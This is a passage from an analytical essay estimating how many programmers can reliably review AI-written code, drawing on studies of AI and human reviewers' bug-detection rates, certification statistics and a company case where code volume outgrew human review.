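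When agents missed a bug, they had usually looked in the right place but misjudged the code. Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of attempts and commented on that file in 80.2 percent, but identified the bug in 56.2 percent. In one change, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do, and every model accepted the condition as correct although it did something else. A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake, especially because coding agents can produce a fluent description of code that doesn't work.

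Relative to agents, people were better at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs and bugs that made a program unreliable. The way the researchers found the bugs may exaggerate the second difference. Users are more likely to report severe bugs than mild ones, so severe bugs would be common among those that reviewers had missed even if people were equally good at finding both.

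Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if they were independent of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught. Three independent reviewers with that detection rate would together find 96 percent, but an agent that combined three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found only 68.0 percent, and one that combined reviews by three different models found 66.8 percent. Part of the shortfall may be due to how the agent merged the reviews into a ranked list, since the researchers again counted only the first five comments. Still, the models evidently miss many of the same bugs, so a second AI review is a poor substitute for a review by a person who knows the project.

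### Whether assistants narrow the gap between reviewers

None of the studies described here compares how much strong and weak reviewers gain from an assistant. Simple arithmetic suggests that the gap should narrow. Suppose that two reviewers find 20 and 60 percent of defects alone, that the assistant's finds are independent of theirs, and that both accept all its correct comments:

| | Weaker reviewer | Stronger reviewer | Gap |
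|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| With an assistant that finds 42% | 54% | 77% | 23 points |
| With an assistant that finds 72% | 78% | 89% | 11 points |

The weaker reviewer gains more because he leaves more defects for the assistant to find. He still misses twice as many defects as the stronger reviewer in every row, and that ratio may matter more than the gap in points if a single missed vulnerability does serious harm.

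If the assistant is better at finding easy defects, the gap between reviewers should narrow further. Defects that the stronger reviewer finds and the weaker one misses will often be fairly easy, so the assistant is likely to find them too, leaving mostly defects that are hard for everyone.

Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. Participants who were given a complete review, which listed all the planted issues, usually reported every one, so individual differences in finding them nearly disappeared. But that review contained no false alarms. With a less reliable assistant, reviewers have to decide which comments to believe, and weaker reviewers may be worse at this. They might then find as many defects as stronger reviewers, but a smaller share of their reports would be correct.

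The gap could also narrow because strong reviewers rely on the assistant, stop searching and find fewer defects than before. An average for the whole group could hide this, since other reviewers' gains would offset the losses. In the experiment with GPT-4, reviewers reported the same median share of planted issues with and without the AI review. That result is consistent either with no effect on anyone or with opposite effects on different reviewers.

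Reviewers may also differ in how they use an assistant. The time participants spent varied more when they were given an AI review than when they weren't, and Tufano and colleagues suggest that some trusted the AI review more than others did. If so, an assistant would add a new source of differences between reviewers while reducing an existing one.

To find out, researchers could have the same professionals review several pieces of code with known defects, some alone and some with an AI assistant whose comments include a realistic number of false alarms. They would record which defects each person found and which of the assistant's comments each person accepted. In some of the assisted reviews, participants could submit their own findings before seeing the assistant's. This would show how much the defects they miss overlap with those the assistant misses, and whether reading its comments first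 makes them search less.

The researchers would also need a separate test to identify the strong and weak reviewers. If they ranked people by the unassisted reviews from the experiment, some would rank low through bad luck and would appear to improve with the assistant even if it didn't help them.

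## How many programmers could review AI-written code reliably

Nobody appears to have measured how many programmers can reliably review AI-written code. That would require testing a representative sample of programmers on dozens of known defects each. The security experiments tested volunteers and hired reviewers on one to seven defects each. Their results allow a rough estimate, but it depends heavily on what "reliably" means and how widely reviewers differ.

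### What counts as reliable review

For this estimate, a reliable reviewer works alone, without an AI assistant. He knows that he should look for bugs and vulnerabilities but not which kinds, and he meets three conditions:

- He finds at least 80 percent of subtle defects. A subtle defect is one that a reviewer can easily miss after confirming that the code handles ordinary use, such as the flaw in the holiday program that accepted a negative number of days.
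- He raises a false alarm on no more than 5 percent of the changes that contain no defect.
- He reads about 125 lines an hour, Fagan's speed for preparing an inspection.

The thresholds are a choice. A bank might want reviewers who catch 95 percent of the defects in code that moves money, but accept 50 percent for its careers page.

The limit on false alarms has to be strict because most changes presumably contain no subtle defect. Suppose 20 of 400 changes contain one. A reviewer who finds 80 percent of them makes 16 correct reports. If he raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 380 changes, he makes 19 wrong reports, so slightly more than half of his reports are wrong. With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, he would make 76 wrong reports, and authors would soon stop taking him seriously.

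The reading speed also excludes many people, or at least many reviews. Participants in the memory experiment spent 20 to 30 minutes on each large change and found about 35 percent of the defects. One of those changes was 490 lines long and would have taken almost four hours to review at 125 lines an hour. Some participants might have met the standard with that much time, but few employers would give it to them.

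### What it takes to certify one person

To establish with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer's detection rate is above 80 percent, a test must be one that somebody with a rate of exactly 80 percent would pass less than 5 percent of the time. If passing requires a perfect score, the number of seeded defects $n$ must satisfy

$$0.8^n < 0.05$$

The left side is 0.055 with 13 defects and 0.044 with 14, so the reviewer must find 14 out of 14. A test that allows one miss needs 22 defects, and one that allows two needs 30. These numbers hold only if the defects are comparable and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another.

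The same calculation shows how little a perfect score on a shorter test establishes:

| Score | Detection rate established with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | above 5% |
| 2 of 2 | above 22% |
| 7 of 7 | above 65% |
| 14 of 14 | above 80% |

None of the security experiments could therefore have certified anybody, even someone who found everything.

A 14-defect test would also fail most good reviewers. Someone who finds 90 percent of such defects has only a 23 percent chance of finding all 14. The test would need about 90 defects to give that person an 80 percent chance of passing while still failing 95 percent of reviewers at the threshold.

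Checking the false alarm rate takes even more material. To show that it is below 5 percent, a reviewer must get through 59 clean changes without a false alarm. Adding 14 faulty changes brings the total to 73. If each change is about 60 lines long and takes half an hour, the test lasts about 36 hours, nearly a working week. Somebody must also check that the clean changes contain no defects.

Even then, more than 5 percent of the people who pass a test with "95 percent confidence" may fall short of the standard. Suppose that 1,000 people take the 14-defect test, and that 100 of them have a detection rate of 90 percent and the rest have a rate of 75 percent. About 23 of the first group and 16 of the second will pass, so about four in ten of those who pass will fall short. An employer could reduce this problem by testing only people who have already shown some promise.

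### From two textbook flaws to a share of developers

The 2022 security experiment by Braz and colleagues is the best starting point, because every participant had two vulnerabilities to find. None of the 33 people who received no security instructions found both, though with a group that small, the true share could be as high as about 9 percent. Of the 117 who knew to look for security problems, 43 (37 percent) found both.

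These figures are rough bounds for a much easier task than reliable review. The change was only 160 lines long, and both flaws are well known. A reviewer who knows that MD5 should not be used to protect passwords can recognise that mistake from a single word.

The share of instructed reviewers who found both flaws, 37 percent, also overestimates how many were reliable, because some found both by luck. An unreliable reviewer with an even chance of noticing each flaw will still find both a quarter of the time. The instructed reviewers found 54 percent of the flaws on average, and the standard deviation of their true detection rates was probably about 28 percentage points. If those rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 100 percent), about 23 percent of the reviewers had a true rate above 80 percent for flaws of this kind.

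The estimate also has to account for subtle flaws being harder to find. In the 2021 experiment, only 32 percent of reviewers had found the unchecked number of days by the end, even after learning that the change contained a vulnerability. Dividing every 2022 reviewer's odds of finding a flaw by four gives a similar average detection rate of about 31 percent, down from 54. Under this adjustment, a reviewer needs to find 94 percent of textbook flaws to find 80 percent of subtle ones.

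The table shows the share of instructed reviewers above 80 percent for three values of the spread that cover the range of uncertainty in the earlier estimate.

| Standard deviation between reviewers | Above 80% on textbook flaws | Above 80% on subtle flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 9% | 0.4% |
| 28 points | 23% | 7% |
| 34 points | 32% | 17% |

The middle estimate is therefore that 7 percent of developers, or about one in fourteen, could reliably detect subtle flaws. The estimate would be 23 percent if the required detection rate were 50 percent instead of 80, and 3 percent if it were 90. It would be 4 percent if subtle flaws divided the odds of detection by seven instead of four. Seven is roughly the gap between the two flaws in the 2021 experiment.

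The estimate of seven percent is more likely to be too high than too low. The participants were volunteers, and Braz and colleagues say their sample does not represent all developers. Part of the spread probably came from how long people spent reviewing and how long they were interrupted, so some of the people above 80 percent that day would not be every day. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which the paper doesn't report. However, some participants would probably do better on code they knew.

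As far as anyone knows, none of these reviewers was looking at AI-written code. If the subtle defects in such code come mostly from misunderstood tasks and forgotten edge cases, the estimate should apply to it reasonably well. But AI-written code can look unusually tidy, and no experiment has measured how much that affects reviewers.

### From a share to a number of people

The US had 1,717,800 software developer jobs in 2025 and another 187,600 for quality assurance analysts and testers, according to a fairly solid count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

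Worldwide counts differ much more:

- SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) estimates that there are 48.4 million developers.
- Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* gives 27 million.
- JetBrains' *Data Playground* gives 20.8 million professional developers in 2025.

JetBrains explains that SlashData includes students and hobbyists, while its own model counts only employed people. This accounts for only part of the gap. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* reports that SlashData counted 36.5 million professionals at the start of 2025, still about 75 percent more than JetBrains. The JetBrains figure is more cautious, although it too includes some people who don't mainly write code, such as data analysts and database administrators.

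Not all professional developers review code. The JetBrains page shows a breakdown only for India, where 1,916,000 of 2,846,000 professional developers do, or about two thirds. The estimate below includes those who don't, since the question is how many people could review code.

Counts of application-security staff, who look for vulnerabilities in software, are much less certain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives 192,900 jobs in 2025, but most of the duties it lists concern networks, such as monitoring for break-ins and maintaining firewalls, so many of these analysts may never review source code.

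A ratio of security staff to developers is more useful. Black Duck (2025), which sells application-security products, surveyed 121 organisations for its yearly Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). These organisations had 11,100 security professionals for 270,000 developers, about one for every 24. An earlier edition, summarised in Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019), reported one member of a central software security group for every 73 developers. That group had 13 people on average, and a typical "satellite" of helpers elsewhere in the company had 110. The newer total averages 92 people per organisation, so it probably includes many such helpers.

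Applying the two ratios to all US developers gives about 71,000 and 24,000 security staff. Both numbers are probably too high, because the survey includes some of the world's most advanced organisations, and many small companies have no security staff.

No experiment shows what share of these specialists would meet the standard. The two security engineers who tried the 2022 task found both flaws, but that result rules out only shares below about 22 percent, and only for textbook flaws. The table uses assumed shares of 20, 50 and 100 percent for specialists, and the larger of the two staff counts. For developers, the low and middle columns use the subtle-flaw shares for spreads of 19 and 28 points. The high column is calculated as if subtle flaws were no harder to find than textbook ones.

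| Group | Number of people | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US software developers | 1.7 million | 7,000 (0.4%) | 120,000 (7%) | 400,000 (23%) |
| Professional developers worldwide | 20.8 million | 83,000 (0.4%) | 1.5 million (7%) | 4.8 million (23%) |
| US application-security staff | 71,000 | 14,000 (20%) | 35,000 (50%) | 71,000 (100%) |
| Application-security staff worldwide | 860,000 | 170,000 (20%) | 430,000 (50%) | 860,000 (100%) |

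Adding the rows for developers and specialists would double-count people who belong to both groups, but comparing the rows provides a weak check on the estimates. If even a fifth of US specialists qualify, that is 14,000 people, twice the low estimate for all developers. Either there are fewer capable specialists than the table assumes, or the low estimate for developers is too low.

The estimate depends most on the assumed spread between reviewers. For subtle flaws, raising the standard deviation from 19 to 34 points increases the share of reliable reviewers about fortyfold, from 0.4 to 17 percent. Lowering the required detection rate from 90 to 50 percent increases the share about eightfold, and treating subtle flaws as no harder than textbook ones triples it. Using the largest worldwide headcount instead of the smallest multiplies the number of reliable reviewers by only about 2.3. The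 spread matters this much because the average reviewer detects far fewer than 80 percent of subtle flaws. Only reviewers far above average qualify, and a small change in the spread greatly changes their number.

Testing a few hundred professionals on twenty or thirty subtle defects each would therefore improve the estimate far more than a better count of developers, which would help only a little.

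### How much code there is to review

Whether 7 percent is enough depends on how much code there is to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged code changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone could use them.

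It reached the goal in the tenth month. The table compares April 2026 with the months before the goal, though some of the earlier figures are approximate.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

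By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as AI-written. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer.

The number of changes that received a written comment from a person rose by roughly two thirds, even though their share fell from 39 percent to 21 percent, because the total volume grew so much. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it is impossible to tell from the records how many.

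#### Comparing the code with the people

At 125 lines an hour, a 61-line change takes about half an hour to review, so one developer's 44 changes a month take about 22 hours. If a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month, every hundred developers would need about 14 reviewers. Before the goal, each developer made 21 changes of 35 lines a month, which would take about 6 hours to review, so every hundred developers would have needed about 4 full-time reviewers.

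If 7 percent of developers are reliable reviewers, they could have read all the code before the goal by spending about half their time on it. By April 2026 they could have read only half the code, even if they did nothing else. On the low estimate they could have read about 3 percent of it, and on the high estimate they could have read all of it in roughly 60 percent of their time.

The real need is probably greater, because a few very large changes usually raise the average well above the median. But much of the code may not need this kind of reading. For example, a change to a help page is very unlikely to give a stranger access to a customer's account.

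He and colleagues describe the company as close to an ideal case for AI tools, so most employers should expect a smaller increase. They can't attribute the company's whole increase to AI, because developers chose when to start using the tools. They compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The cause hardly matters to reviewers, who have to read the changes either way.

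#### Did the quality of the code suffer?

Quality did not obviously collapse under the lighter review. The share of changes that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, which people usually notice soon after release. It is very weak evidence about vulnerabilities, because developers undo a change only when somebody has noticed a problem. He and colleagues also warn that these measures miss defects and incidents, and that the company may have used AI for safer changes.

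#### How much effort AI-written code takes to review

At the same company, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They received about 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The extra time may reflect a longer queue rather than more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds. The two results differ on rounds, but neither suggests that AI-written code is quicker to review.

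Developers report in surveys that review takes effort, although most of these surveys come from companies that sell tools for it. In a survey by Sonar, a code review company, developers said that AI helped write up to 42 percent of the code they committed. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that 38 percent found AI-written code harder to review than their colleagues' code, and that fewer than half reviewed it before committing it. These figures don't establish that developers skip the check because of the extra effort, although the article's headline presents that as the reason. Code that nobody checks before committing may also get a review later. In a Cloudsmith survey that ITPro also mentions, 67 percent of developers said they reviewed code before deployment.

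Sonar also found that 96 percent of developers don't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but a sensible developer doesn't fully trust a colleague's code either. A more relevant finding for subtle defects is that 61 percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

Black Duck's *The State of AI Powered Software Development* surveyed 831 engineers and operations staff in March 2026 about problems with AI-generated code. Manual review was the most common bottleneck, named by 52 percent, followed by security testing at 51 percent. Respondents estimated that AI saved them an average of eight hours a week. If they spent those hours reading code, they would cover the 22 hours a month calculated above, but employers who buy AI tools to get more features are unlikely to use the time that way.

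*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most changes written by a person together with an AI tool were closed without an explicit review. About two thirds of these changes came from people with no ownership of the code they were changing. Changes from contributors with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. For changes that people wrote alone, the pattern was reversed.

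### Whether the number of unaided experts matters

There is a case for worrying, because most developers probably don't meet a standard that is not especially demanding. A reviewer who meets it can still miss one in five subtle vulnerabilities. The middle estimate is that one developer in fourteen meets it, and most of the weaknesses in the data probably make that estimate too high. These developers also have other work, since the best reviewers are often the people a company most wants designing its systems. Meanwhile, the amount of code per developer at one company more than tripled within about a year.

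A company with 200 developers might have 14 reliable reviewers, but it couldn't easily identify them. Years of experience are a poor predictor of reviewing ability, and a proper test takes about a week per candidate and still rejects most of the reliable reviewers.

The case against worrying is that companies need their whole process, not one unaided person, to find 80 percent of the defects, and that several cheap measures reduce how much depends on the reviewer.

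The easiest measure is to tell reviewers what to look for, as in the 2022 experiment. The 7 percent estimate is for reviewers who already have such instructions, so this can't raise it further, but many teams don't give them. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because nobody has tested whether a reminder about security still works on a reviewer's fortieth change of the month.

Specialisation reduces the amount of code that needs an expert. If one change in ten touches something dangerous, such as passwords or payments, a hundred developers need fewer than two full-time reliable reviewers instead of 14. Seven people could easily share that work. Deciding which changes are dangerous is difficult, though, because the developer who didn't realise that a log would contain passwords wouldn't have sent that change to a specialist.

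Several ordinary reviewers can also replace one good one. Three people who each find 42 percent of subtle defects would together find 80 percent if their misses were independent. But reviewers usually miss many of the same defects, and having three people read each change would triple the reading.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant changes the estimate most. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 found 64 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. With an assistant that good, a person needs to find only 44 percent of the defects on their own for the two together to find 80 percent. Under the middle assumptions, about 28 percent of developers could find that share of subtle flaws, four times as many as could find 80 percent alone. In the United States, that would be about 480,000 people instead of 120,000.

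This figure assumes that the assistant does as well on subtle vulnerabilities as on the known bugs in that test. Like the earlier estimates for people and agents combined, it also assumes that reviewers accept the assistant's correct comments and search as hard as they would without it. It does not account for the assistant's false alarms.

Testing catches some defects that no reviewer would notice, and automatic scanners easily find known vulnerabilities in third-party packages. Neither helps much when everyone has misunderstood what the program should do.

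For most software, the second case seems stronger. A company that reminds its reviewers about security, sends dangerous changes to specialists and uses a good assistant can probably manage with few reviewers who would meet the standard alone. But where a single missed vulnerability could do serious harm, even a combined detection rate of 80 percent is not enough. The defects that get past the tests, the assistant and an ordinary reviewer will tend to be the hardest to find, and catching them still depends on the small group of reviewers who are much better than average.
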